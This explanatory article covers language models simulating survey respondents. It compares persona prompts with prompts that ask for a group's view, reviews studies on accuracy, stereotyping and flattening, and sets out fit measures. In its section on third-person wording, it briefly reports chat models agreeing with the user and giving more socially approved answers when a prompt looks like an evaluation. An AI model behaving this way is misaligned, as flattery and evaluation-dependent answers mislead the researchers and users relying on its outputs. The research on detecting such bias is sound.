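# Asking a language model to predict a group's opinion or to answer as a member of it

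## Asking for a group's view and asking for a persona

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can answer an opinion survey in place of people who never took it. Researchers use such answers to pilot questionnaires and to estimate what a population thinks, and they request them in two main ways. For example, the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, has asked how much more remains to be done to give Americans of every race and ethnic background equal rights, with the options a lot, a little and nothing at all. A researcher who wants the Republican answer can ask the model "What percentage of Republicans would choose each option?", or can type "You are a Republican", add the question, and record the option the model chooses.

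The question about percentages is a perspective-taking prompt, which asks the model to describe, as an outside observer, what a person or group would think or answer. "You are a Republican" is a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a particular person or group member. A simulated respondent is a model's answer used in place of a human's in a survey or experiment.

### How a model arrives at an answer

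A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gives the example that "home" is more likely than "bananas" after "Can you come", but less likely after "Can you eat". Prompts for opinions also change which words are likely to follow. "What percentage of Republicans" raises the probability of figures like those in reports of polls. "You are a Republican" raises the probability of what Republicans tend to write and of what other people write when they imitate Republicans, and the instruction does not distinguish between them.

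Companies train chat models further on human judgements of which replies are better, which makes the models more helpful but also narrows their output. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) describes a base model, one without this extra training, as a mixture of voices from millions of authors, and chat models as often defaulting to a single voice that is liberal, professional and cautious. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) found extreme narrowing in OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which typically put more than 0.99 of its probability on one option of a survey question, even on topics that divide the public.

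A perspective-taking prompt produces an estimate about other people, and a persona prompt produces an imitation of one of them. Both can be wrong about Republicans, and bias from training can skew both. Neither reveals an opinion that the model holds. If the prompt says "Democrat" instead of "Republican", the same model will answer for the other party just as fluently. Santurkar and colleagues use the phrase "LM opinions" only for brevity, and explain in a footnote that they take the output to reflect the people involved in designing the model.

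### The first silicon samples

Argyle and colleagues turned the persona prompt into a survey method, using GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. They started from real participants in the American National Election Studies, an academic survey of US voters. For each participant, they wrote a first-person self-description, which they called a backstory, from up to ten recorded facts such as race, age, party and church attendance. A backstory is a narrative of a person's life placed in the prompt to define a persona, though these early ones were closer to lists of facts written as sentences ("Politically, I am a strong Republican"). GPT-3 then completed a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for". They called the resulting set of imitation voters a "silicon sample".

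The model's overall predictions were close to the human results. For 2012 it gave Mitt Romney an average probability of 0.391, against a share of 0.404 among the human participants. For Donald Trump the figures were 0.432 against 0.477 in 2016 and 0.472 against 0.412 in 2020, an election later than anything in GPT-3's training data. The team also compared individual silicon voters with their real counterparts, counting any probability above one half as a Republican vote, and found agreement in 85% to 89% of cases. Agreement was 97% among strong partisans, whose backstories nearly reveal their vote. Among pure independents, who are a harder test, it was between 53% and 62%, little better than chance.

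Santurkar and colleagues tried persona prompts on far more topics, with less encouraging results. From 15 Pew polls they built OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions with the answers of 60 US demographic groups, and ran nine models on it. They steered the models toward a group in three formats. QA gives the group label as the answer to an earlier multiple-choice question, BIO gives it in a free-text reply to a biographical question, and PORTRAY instructs the model to pretend to be a member of the group. They tested this steering on 22 groups and 500 contentious questions, scoring each question by whichever format did best. Most models moved somewhat closer to the target group, but still represented some groups better than others.

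All three formats are persona prompts, so the study doesn't compare them with asking for the group's view. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) classify the formats as third-person framing, although PORTRAY tells the model to be a member of the group and the other two have it continue an interview as one. Researchers have since used silicon sampling with much stronger models. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared a fast and a slow method using OpenAI's GPT 5.4, and samples from both still diverged meaningfully from the human ones.

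### Four differences between the requests

The question about percentages and the line "You are a Republican" differ in more than grammar. Such requests have four properties that can vary independently.

One difference is whether the model answers as somebody or about somebody. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that simulated research subjects are a promising method. They call answering as somebody "LLM-as-a-subject" and answering about somebody "LLM-as-an-expert" (LLM stands for large language model). They suggest shifting toward the expert version, partly because chat training rewards agreeable replies and real survey respondents are less agreeable. They expect the expert version's advantage to grow as companies do more of this training, but concede that they could be wrong.

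A model that answers in the voice of a group member may not give the answer a member would give. Kang and colleagues distinguish a model that answers as a member would from one that answers as outsiders believe a member would. To tell these apart, they chose questions on which members and outsiders are known to differ, such as whether the supporters of each US party would subvert democracy to help their own side. Some of their questions combine the two kinds of prompt by giving a persona a perspective-taking task, in which a simulated Democrat has to estimate what Republicans would do.

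Prompts also differ in whether they concern one person or a group. A perspective-taking prompt about one particular person's reaction is an observer framing. "You are a Republican" looks like a prompt about one person but specifies only a group, and since Republicans disagree with each other, no single answer to it is correct. This affects the scoring. Individual accuracy is how often the model gives the answer that a particular real person gave, and measuring it requires a persona modelled on that person. Aggregate accuracy is how closely the simulated response distribution (the share of a group that chooses each answer) matches the human one. Argyle and colleagues claimed only aggregate accuracy and did not expect their silicon voters to reproduce the answers of the individuals behind them.

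The form of the output varies too. A distribution prompt asks the model to state a probability or share for every answer option instead of picking one. It usually goes with the outside voice, but a persona can yield a distribution as well. Santurkar and colleagues obtained theirs by reading the probabilities that the model assigned to the answer letters. Other researchers run the same persona many times and count the answers. Their results depend heavily on temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks a less likely token. Czolgowski and Iyasele list studies that used values from 0 to 1. At 0 the software always picks the likeliest token, so a hundred runs of one persona prompt give the same answer every time and show none of the variety within the group.

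Finally, the description of the person in a prompt can range from one word to a life history. Czolgowski and Iyasele state four facts: country, sex, age group and education. Kang and colleagues use backstories written as interview transcripts, which average 2,500 tokens. Anthis and colleagues describe a project that interviewed 1,052 Americans for one to two hours each and put the transcripts into the prompts. Unlike a change of voice, extra detail gives the model more information.

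Even with only two settings for each property, there are sixteen possible requests. An experiment that compares "You are a Republican, choose an answer" with "What percentage of Republicans would choose each answer?" tests only two of them. If the second does better, the reason may be the outside voice, the use of the group as the unit, or the request for percentages, and the experiment does not show which.

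### What psychologists mean by perspective-taking

In psychology, "perspective-taking" often means imagining oneself in another person's place. This is closer to a persona prompt than to a perspective-taking prompt, so the shared name is not a reason to apply the psychological findings to perspective-taking prompts.

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of perspective-taking. In *Perspective-Taking*, Batson et al. (1997) had undergraduates listen to a staged radio interview and compared imagining how another person feels with imagining how you would feel. They argued that imagining the other's feelings evokes empathy, while imagining your own evokes both empathy and distress. The imagine-other instruction resembles an observer framing because the listener stays outside the situation. The imagine-self instruction places the listener in the situation with their own character intact, whereas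 a persona prompt replaces the character as well.

Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, ran 25 experiments on whether trying to imagine another person's perspective makes people more accurate. Their standard instruction was to put oneself in the other person's shoes "as if you were that person", which is about as close to a persona prompt as an instruction to a person can get. A control group received no such instruction.

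In the first fifteen experiments, participants read strangers' emotions from faces, eyes or postures, told fake smiles from real ones, or tried to spot lies. Those given the instruction reported trying harder to see the other person's perspective and took longer, but were slightly less accurate, by 0.26 of a standard deviation (95% interval 0.12 to 0.40). In the next nine, most participants predicted the tastes and opinions of a romantic partner or of a stranger they had just met. The instruction again lowered accuracy slightly on one measure, by 0.16 of a standard deviation, and made no reliable difference on two others. In a separate survey, about two thirds of respondents predicted that the instruction would help.

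Two of these experiments added a version that resembles the outside voice. In one of them, some participants imagined what they would think if they were their partner, and others concentrated on what the partner thinks. Those who imagined being the partner did slightly better in both experiments, but the difference was not statistically significant on any measure. Israelashvili, Sauter and Fischer (2020), in *Different faces of empathy*, found much the same with instructions modelled on those of Batson et al. Across four studies, 803 participants watched people describe painful experiences and rated what the speakers had felt. Neither the self-focused nor the other-focused instruction consistently affected accuracy.

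These experiments tested people, who must set aside their own views to take someone else's. A language model may have different obstacles. Eyal and colleagues found that the instruction made answers less self-centred in a test of false beliefs, but it did not replace the participant's own view with a more accurate one. This is probably because an instruction to adopt a viewpoint adds no facts about the person who holds it, which is also true of a prompt. In their last experiment, accuracy did rise among participants who could learn the other person's views in conversation. For a model, a detailed backstory is closer to that conversation than the words "you are", which add no such information.

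### Measuring fit and measuring exaggeration

Researchers commonly use three measures of the gap between a simulated response distribution, p, and a human one, q. The shares that choose option i are pᵢ and qᵢ.

Total variation distance is the share of answers that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, m, where mᵢ = ½(pᵢ + qᵢ):

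JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

Total variation distance and Jensen-Shannon divergence both run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, but their values are not interchangeable. For small gaps, the Jensen-Shannon divergence shrinks roughly with the square of the gap, so it is much smaller than the total variation distance for the same pair. Some papers report the square root of the divergence instead.

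Wasserstein distance takes account of the order of the options. Let Pⱼ and Qⱼ be the shares that choose option j or any option before it, and sum over every option except the last:

W(p, q) = Σ |Pⱼ − Qⱼ|

Santurkar and colleagues explain why the order of the answer options matters. Suppose that everyone in a survey answers "A great deal" on a four-step scale that ends in "Not at all". One model puts all its probability on "A fair amount", the neighbouring step, and another puts all of it on "Not at all". Total variation distance and Jensen-Shannon divergence are both 1 for each model, but Wasserstein distance is 1 for the first model and 3 for the second. Dividing the Wasserstein distance by the number of options minus one gives a value from 0 to 1, and their alignment score is 1 minus this value, averaged over questions.

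All of these describe aggregate accuracy for one group at a time. None of them registers whether two groups differ from each other by the right amount. For that, researchers can use eta-squared, the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains: the variation between group averages divided by the total variation. With a yes-or-no question and two groups of equal size, in which shares a and b say yes and m is their average, it comes to:

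η² = (a − b)² / (4m(1 − m))

An invented example shows how the measures can give different results. In group A, 55% of people agree with a statement, and in group B 45% do. Group membership explains very little of the variation in opinion (eta-squared is 0.01). We can simulate the groups in three ways. In the first, personas always give their group's more common answer, so every persona in A agrees and none in B does. The second is a forecast of 60% agreement in A and 40% in B. The third is a forecast of 50% in both. The last column of the table gives individual accuracy, assuming each person's predicted answer is drawn at random according to the stated shares.

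| Source of answers | A agrees | B agrees | Total variation distance | Eta-squared | Individual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 45% | – | 0.01 | – |
| Personas giving the commoner answer | 100% | 0% | 0.45 | 1 | 55% |
| Forecast of 60% and 40% | 60% | 40% | 0.05 | 0.04 | 51% |
| Forecast of 50% for both | 50% | 50% | 0.05 | 0 | 50% |

Always choosing the most likely answer causes two errors in the personas' responses. The first is flattening, the loss of real variety within a group. In group A, 45% of people disagree with the statement, but none of the personas do. The second is caricature, the exaggeration of differences between groups. Group membership predicts opinion perfectly among the personas, more strongly than it does among real people.

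The forecast of 60% and 40% is good by the usual standard. It misses by five points in each group, a total variation distance of 0.05 and a Jensen-Shannon divergence of about 0.002. But it exaggerates the difference between the groups, with an eta-squared four times the human figure. The bland forecast has exactly the same distance but erases the difference, which is flattening between groups. Distance alone cannot distinguish these two forecasts, so a paper that reports only distances can hide a moderate caricature. Ratios can also mislead, since four times a very small number is still small. Group membership explains 4% of the variation in the forecast and all of it in the personas.

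Pooling the two groups hides even more, because agreement is then 50% in every row of the table. The personas match the population's total exactly while misrepresenting both of its halves. Argyle and colleagues' close vote totals could hide the same kind of error, which is one reason they went on to check subgroups.

Individual accuracy favors the personas, even though they caricature the groups. Their answers match those of 55% of real people, the best possible result when only the group label is known. The forecasts do worse, and even answers drawn from the true distribution of human answers would match only 50.5%. A researcher who chose among prompts by individual accuracy would therefore pick the one that removes all disagreement within the groups.

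Real models have given answers close to those in the personas' row. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003, with no persona in the prompt, gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. On contentious topics, its answers converged on the most common views of liberals and moderates. They point out that the model would have seemed highly representative of Democrats if its answers had been compared only with the most common Democratic answer. Eta-squared can detect this kind of error, as can a stereotyping index for survey answers and a measure of how far a model exaggerates the differences between countries.

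## Changing only the wording: second person, third person and interview

Voice is the easiest property of a prompt to change alone. A researcher can keep the description, question and answer options the same and replace only "You are a Hispanic woman" with "Think of a Hispanic woman". If models were reliably more accurate when answering about somebody than when answering as somebody, they should do better with the second wording.

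### Nine ways to introduce a person

*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison on a large scale. It first reviewed 47 papers that simulate personas and found three common formats. Thirty papers addressed the model directly ("You are a ..."), and 14 described somebody in the third person ("Think of a ..."). Four used an interview, a transcript in which a person has already stated their gender and race and the model supplies the next answer. The papers signalled identity with an explicit label ("a Hispanic woman"), a structured label that also names the category ("a person of gender 'female'"), or only a title and surname ("Ms. Garcia").

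Lutz and colleagues combined three formats with three kinds of label to make nine types of prompt, and tried them all on five open models (models that anyone can download) with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The personas were White, Black, Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic men, women and nonbinary people, 15 groups in all. Every prompt also had a second phrasing, such as "Act as a ..." instead of "You are a ...", to check that the results did not depend on a few words. The models wrote self-descriptions and social media bios and answered survey questions as these personas.

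The team measured stereotyping by counting marked words, using a method by Cheng and colleagues. Marked words appear significantly more often in the texts for one group than in those for a reference group, here White people for race and men for gender. "Resilience" and "strength" were marked words for Black personas, and "heritage" was one for most non-White groups. The team also measured semantic diversity. Software converts each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and semantic diversity is the average distance between the lists for texts written for the same group with the same type of prompt. A low value indicates flattening within the group.

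Neither measure uses texts by real people. Lutz and colleagues instead argue that simulated self-descriptions should not differ by race and gender, because there is little evidence that these alone set real people's self-descriptions apart. A high count of marked words is therefore a sign of stereotyping, but it can't establish caricature in the strict sense, which means exaggerating a difference that exists between real people.

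The survey task does have a human benchmark. It used 100 Pew questions from OpinionQA and eight of the 15 groups, the ones OpinionQA covers. The team computed the Wasserstein distance between the model's probabilities for the answer options and the distribution of the group's real answers.

### What the third person and the interview changed

OLMo-2-7B, the smallest model, came closest to the human answers. With explicit labels, its average distance from them was 0.14 in both the second and third person and 0.12 in the interview format. Random answers would have scored 0.25.

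The table gives the estimated effect of replacing direct address with another format, holding the label, the group and the phrasing constant. Negative numbers are improvements. The "gap between groups" is the standard deviation of the marked-word counts across groups, which is small when a model stereotypes all groups about equally. Asterisks mark effects significant at the 5% level.

| Measure and format | OLMo-2-7B | OLMo-2-32B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-3-27B |
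|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked words, third person | −1.0* | −0.1 | +1.5* | −1.5 | +2.7 |
| Marked words, interview | −3.5* | −3.7* | −6.1* | −11.6* | −15.3* |
| Gap between groups, third person | −0.6 | −0.9 | +0.8 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Gap between groups, interview | −2.6* | −4.9* | −2.9* | −5.3* | −10.0* |
| Opinion distance, third person | +0.007* | +0.001 | −0.005* | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| Opinion distance, interview | −0.009* | −0.013* | −0.019* | −0.002 | −0.006* |

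Using the third person had little effect. It changed opinion distance significantly in only two models, lowering it in one and raising it in the other, and even the larger change was tiny compared with the remaining distance of about 0.14. Its effect on marked words was just as inconsistent, and it did not significantly change the gap between groups in any model. It also slightly lowered semantic diversity in three models. The interview format reduced both marked words and the gap between groups in all five models, as did using names, and it brought survey answers closer to the human ones in four.

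The survey results for Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B provide little evidence either way about the effect of voice, because under most prompts these models were no closer to the human distributions than random answers were. In 88% of cases, Llama-3.3-70B put more than 0.999 of its probability on a single option. It was fairly good at picking the majority's answer, but changing "you are" to "think of" did not spread its probability over the other options.

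The third person made a large difference to the language of the answers. All the prompts were in English, yet the models sometimes wrote a Hispanic persona's self-description in another language or in a mixture, such as "Coffee, libros, y buena vibra". Lutz and colleagues interpret this as a form of the stereotype that Hispanic Americans are permanent foreigners. The table shows how often it happened when the prompt used an explicit label.

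| Model | Direct address | Third person | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-32B | 72.2% | 98.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 36.5% | 69.5% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 31.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.3% | 2.8% | 12.6% |

Third-person wording nearly doubled the rate in Gemma and also raised it in the larger OLMo model, but reduced it almost to zero in OLMo-2-7B. The wording can therefore have a large effect for a particular model and group, but testing one model doesn't reveal even the direction of the effect in another. The interview format also made the results worse in Llama-3.1-8B.

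### Why an interview might help

The interview differs from direct address in much more than voice. Its template opens with "You are an interviewee", so it is still a persona prompt. It then adds a question listing the possible genders and a first-person reply, a similar question and reply about race, and an exchange about where the person lives. Any of these additions could have caused the improvement.

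Lutz and colleagues suggest that small changes in phrasing lead a model to draw on different associations from its training, and that explicit demographic terms are especially closely tied to stereotypes. Transcripts may also help because they resemble training data in which people speak for themselves, whereas much of the text containing the words "Hispanic woman" is by other people. Or the format may help by making race less prominent, since it is one routine answer among several. The experiment was not designed to separate these explanations.

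Two of its results offer slight evidence about them. Structured labels reduced marked words in all five models even without an interview, so wording that resembles a questionnaire may account for part of the gain. Phrasing also had much less influence than format overall. Since the second phrasing of the interview called the participants "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2", this suggests that the word "interviewer" is not essential, though the team did not report results for the two interview phrasings separately.

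One drawback of the interview is that it made some models more likely to drop the role, either by refusing or by answering as an AI assistant. Gemma did this in up to 100% of its answers for some combinations of prompt and group, especially for nonbinary personas in interviews. The team removed such answers before scoring the texts. With fewer texts, fewer words can reach statistical significance, so the removal may account for part of Gemma's large drop in marked words. It can't explain the whole effect, because three of the other models almost never left the role and also improved.

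Names reduced marked words everywhere, but they improved survey answers in only one model and worsened them in another. A surname also indicates a person's group less reliably than a label does. One of the surnames chosen to indicate a Black American was Jeanbaptiste, and one model described "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" as a history enthusiast from Paris. Some of the texts with few marked words may therefore describe people the model did not identify as members of the intended group. The evidence for the interview format is stronger, because it improved both the texts and the survey answers.

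### How far outside is the third person?

"Think of a Hispanic woman" is a weak form of perspective-taking. In the writing tasks, the next sentence was "How would she describe herself?", followed by an instruction to return only the self-description, so the model had to produce the woman's own words whichever voice the prompt used. The survey task used the wording "How would she answer the following question", which is closer to perspective-taking, but it still concerned one imaginary woman and required a single answer.

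Lutz and colleagues found that the grammatical person makes little consistent difference when everything else about the request stays the same. They did not use any of their nine prompts to ask for the share of Hispanic women who hold an opinion, or to set up an observer who predicts somebody's reaction, as some experiments on persuasion do. They also did not check whether the personas sounded like members of the group or like outsiders imitating them. Their results therefore leave open whether asking for a group's view is better than asking for a persona.

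### An earlier test of second and third person

Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, had already compared second-person and third-person instructions in 16 models, most of them now obsolete. They tried to steer each model towards a chosen value or trait and measured how far its answers to a psychological questionnaire moved. The second-person version began "You are a person attributing extremely more importance to", followed by the target, such as high individualism. The third-person version began "The following are answers from a person" and continued in the same way. They put these instructions either in the user's message or in the system message, the separate text that sets a chat model's general behaviour.

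They used three questionnaires: one on personal values such as power and benevolence, one on cultural values and one on the "Big Five" personality traits. For each they computed a controllability score. After rescaling all questionnaire scores to run from 0 to 1, the score for one target is

controllability = (mean score on the targeted dimensions) − (mean score on all other dimensions)

A model's result is the average over all the targets and, for most models, over 50 random orderings of the answer options. Suppose the prompt describes a person who prizes power and achievement, and the model's answers average 0.9 on those two values and 0.3 on the other eight. Its controllability for this target is then 0.6. If the instruction doesn't affect a model's answers, its score will usually be near zero.

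Kovač and colleagues concluded that no method was consistently better. For example, with the instruction in the system message, the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 scored 0.681 on personal values in the second person and 0.561 in the third. On personality, the June version of the same model scored 0.333 in the second person and 0.400 in the third. Most of the models that responded to steering at all did better with the second person on personal values and with the third person on personality, but GPT-4 did slightly better with the third person on both. The study does not explain why the questionnaire should matter.

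Their third-person prompt doesn't take much of an outside view either, because it introduces a person's answers and the model then fills them in. That is closer to an interview transcript than to a question about what somebody thinks.

A high controllability score also doesn't show that a model's answers are accurate. Nobody compared them with the answers of real people who prize power. Such people presumably care about their friends and safety too, but a model gets the maximum score of 1 only if its persona rates power and achievement as high as possible and everything else as low as possible. The score therefore rewards exaggeration, so the wording that scores highest could be the worse choice for simulating a population.

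In the same paper, Kovač and colleagues gave ChatGPT the questionnaires after showing it irrelevant text, such as the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article on jazz or reggae, or after formatting the questions as computer code. Almost all the values it expressed shifted significantly. A difference between the answers to one second-person prompt and one third-person prompt may therefore have nothing to do with the change of grammatical person.

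### Newer tests on survey answers

Two more recent studies isolate the voice in survey simulations and score the result against real answers. They disagree about which voice is better.

Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, looked for ways to stop models from giving socially approved answers too often. They gave three models 5,441 demographic profiles and ten questions from the American National Election Studies. One of their methods reworded the questions in several ways at once, so they also ran a version that only changed second person to third person, for example from "what do you think" to "what would this respondent think".

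Besides the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the human distribution, they measured a desirability gap, which is the difference between how far the model's answers and the human answers lean towards the approved option, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. The table gives averages over the nine questions that have an approved option, using the absolute size of the gap, with 95% intervals in brackets.

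| Model | Divergence, original wording | Change in third person | Desirability gap, original wording | Change in third person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.172 | −0.039 (−0.070 to −0.007) | 0.314 | −0.064 (−0.122 to −0.006) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.141 | +0.028 (−0.017 to +0.073) | 0.178 | +0.029 (−0.089 to +0.148) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.078 | −0.017 (−0.043 to +0.008) | 0.198 | −0.043 (−0.082 to −0.004) |

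Third-person wording improved the small Llama model's results on both measures and GPT-4.1-mini's on the desirability gap. It did not help the large Llama model, whose results varied widely by question. On racial diversity, third-person wording greatly reduced the large model's lean towards the approved answer but moved its overall distribution further from the human one. On gay marriage, the large model already chose "favor" less often than people do, and third-person wording pushed it further towards "oppose".

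Chapala and colleagues offer three explanations for the improvement where it occurred. First, models tend to give more socially approved answers when a prompt looks like an evaluation, and a question about a third party may look less like one. Second, models tend to agree with the user, which matters less when they report somebody else's opinion. This second explanation fits the reason Anthis and colleagues gave for expecting the "expert" version to gain ground. Third, the wording may turn the task from playing a persona into predicting how people would answer. All three would produce the same result, and the study did not test them against each other. It also used only one wording for each voice and one run of each condition, so the effect may be specific to those phrases.

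Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, came closer to changing only the grammatical person. They took 340 participants in the 2022 General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, and had three newer models predict each person's answers to two questions: whether vaccines are safe, and how much confidence the person had in the federal government to ensure the safety of COVID-19 vaccines. One prompt told the model to record "the respondent's answer" and the other to record "your answer". The prompts otherwise differed only in the tense of the opening clause.

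They measured individual accuracy with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and which penalises large misses more than small ones. The voice had no detectable effect on kappa for any model or question, and every difference was below 0.04. The third person was sometimes worse on two other measures and never detectably better. It increased the average error size in two of six comparisons and the Wasserstein distance from the human distribution in three. The largest change was in Claude Sonnet 4.6 on confidence in the government, where the Wasserstein distance rose by 0.112 out of a maximum of 2.

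It is hard to say why these results differ from those of Chapala and colleagues, because the models, questions and profiles were all different. Two questions about vaccines are also little evidence for a general rule. Huang and Lee also cite Xu and colleagues (2026), who simulated vaccination choices and found that third-person framing changed the predicted vaccination rates in ways that again varied by model.

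The effect of wording on judgements of emotion also depends on the model. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), which compares emotion concepts in people and models, tests replacing "Imagine you are a person who" with "Consider a person who". It reports that the overall arrangement of the emotions stayed largely the same, but one model, Muse Glimmer 30B, rated a distressing situation as less unpleasant, less effortful and less unfair in the third person. This effect of voice does not by itself show which version is closer to human judgement.

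Huang and Lee also show that an apparent effect of voice can come from the prompt's layout. Their main experiment compared a casual second-person prompt, which described the respondent in sentences, with a formal third-person prompt, which listed the same facts as labelled fields. The formal prompt generally produced better individual agreement, but wording and layout had changed together, so they tested all four combinations. On confidence in the government, the list of fields raised weighted kappa by 0.102 in GPT-5.4-mini and by 0.063 in Claude Sonnet 4.6. The formal third-person wording changed it by only +0.023 and −0.014, neither distinguishable from zero, and in Claude it moved the distribution of answers away from the human one.

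## National opinion: flattening and exaggeration between countries

The tests of second- and third-person wording did not measure whether simulated groups differ from each other as much as real ones do. Researchers can check this for nationalities, because international surveys ask people in dozens of countries the same questions.

### Predicting how someone from a country would answer

In an early study of national opinion, *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic compiled 2,556 multiple-choice questions with each country's answers. They took 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, an academic survey of beliefs across the world. They first asked one of Anthropic's chat models the questions unchanged. They then used a perspective-taking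 prompt, beginning each question with "How would someone from [country] answer the following question" for each of six countries.

The model's response distribution came from the probabilities it assigned to the answer options. Its similarity to a country was 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance (usually the square root of the divergence), averaged over questions. A score of 1 is a perfect match. With no country in the prompt, the model's answers were most similar to those of the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When the prompt named a country such as China or Russia, they became most similar to that country's answers. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish without naming a country did not have this effect.

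By this measure the prediction prompt worked, but some answers were caricatures. The model treated disapproval of sex between unmarried adults as typically Russian, although about 31% of both Russians and Americans call it morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8% with no country in the prompt, and 73.9% when the prompt asked about someone from Russia. It then gave "morally acceptable" only 0.5%, although 42.1% of Russians chose it.

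The model's written explanations also relied on generalisations. It cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity to justify its answer on unmarried sex. Asked how important a Russian would consider equal rights for women, it chose "not too important" and described Russia as conservative and male-dominated. For Turkey, the prompt switched the model from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing that people are better off in a free market, although most Turks in the actual survey agreed. The model cited surveys of Turkish citizens to support its answer. Durmus and colleagues suggest that the model had seen too little text about some countries and learned only superficial associations with them.

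These examples show that asking for a prediction can produce caricature, but not how often it does. Nationality may not be the only cause, since the model was also overconfident when no nationality was given. For example, it assigned a probability of 1.35% to preferring a strong economy over a good democracy, which 41.2% of Americans and 83.1% of Russians chose. The model was also not answering entirely as an outside observer, because its reply had to begin with a phrase containing "my answer would be".

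### Being the average person of a country

A widely used persona prompt for nationality comes from *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023). It begins "You are an average human being born in [country] and living in [country]". The study asked five GPT models ten survey questions for each of 107 countries and territories, and averaged the answers over ten variants of the prompt, such as one with "typical person" instead of "average human being".

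Like "You are a Republican", this prompt gives the model no reason to vary its answer from one run to the next.

Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, compared it with two richer kinds of persona. They also proposed a measure, which gives the paper its title, of whether simulated countries differ from each other as much as real ones. The calculation has four steps:

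1. For each question, find the share of each country's respondents who chose each option.
2. Average these shares over all the countries, giving every country equal weight.
3. Compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence between each country's distribution and this average, then take the mean over all countries and questions. This is the cultural divergence, CD.
4. Do the same for the human answers and divide:

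CDP = 100% × CD(simulated) / CD(human)

A score of 100% means the simulated countries are as far from their average, overall, as the real countries are from theirs. A score below 100% indicates flattening between countries, and a score above 100% indicates caricature. At 0%, every simulated country gives the same distribution of answers.

The percentages make the distortions look larger than they are, because the divergence grows roughly with the square of a difference. Chae and colleagues tested this by altering the human data. Increasing every country's deviation from the average by 50% raised the score to between 231% and 254%, and shrinking the deviations to 40% of their real size lowered it to about 15%.

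### Three kinds of persona, two kinds of error

The team used six World Values Survey questions on respect for authority, happiness, trust, abortion, petitions and national pride. The countries were Argentina, Australia, Germany, India, Kenya and the United States. They also used a 50-item personality questionnaire for Argentina, Australia and India. Four open models each simulated 300 respondents per country for each type of persona.

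The first kind was the average person. The second was a short profile with a name, age, appearance, experience and personality, expanded from a one-line description that had been assigned a country. The third was a detailed persona that followed a template with about thirty attributes, including occupation, income, religion, political leaning and exercise habits.

The table gives the results for the World Values Survey questions. "Error" is the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between a simulated country and the real one.

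| Model | Average person: error | CDP | Short profile: error | CDP | Detailed persona: error | CDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.402 | 289% | 0.331 | 99% | 0.339 | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.297 | 461% | 0.181 | 68% | 0.133 | 28% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.247 | 439% | 0.123 | 61% | 0.085 | 27% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.251 | 184% | 0.189 | 44% | 0.224 | 14% |

Across both questionnaires, the average-person prompt scored between 184% and 501%, the short profiles between 44% and 99%, and the detailed personas between 14% and 59%. The detailed personas flattened national differences the most in all eight combinations of model and questionnaire. Yet they had the lowest error in six of the eight and the lowest Wasserstein distance in seven, so a researcher who relied on these usual accuracy measures would usually have chosen the prompt that flattened national differences the most.

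### How accurate answers can lose national differences

Both results are possible because the real countries differ little on these questions. Their average divergence from the common average is only 0.022. A simulation that gave every country the average human distribution would have a CDP of 0%, but its error would be 0.022, about a quarter of the lowest error in the table. On the personality questionnaire, where countries differ even less, erasing every national difference would add an error equal to only 2.3% of the models' median error.

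The error therefore depends mostly on how well a simulation matches the pattern of answers that these countries share. Detailed personas probably match this pattern well because their varied attributes spread the answers over several options, as human disagreement does.

Chae and colleagues acknowledge that the flattening in their results may come partly from how they drew the simulated people's attributes. The template named the country, but the religions, political leanings and other attributes came from the same fixed list for every country, so the simulated Kenyans had much the same mix of backgrounds as the simulated Germans.

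Other evidence suggests that detailed personas need not flatten differences between countries if the detail comes from the population being simulated. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, turned the survey answers of real people in each country into short descriptions of their values, then had models answer other questions as those people. For most combinations of model and country, this predicted national averages better than naming the country did. The gains were largest for countries such as Ghana that are scarce in training data. However, these personas contained real answers to related questions, which is far more information than a country's name.

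### What a high score can mean

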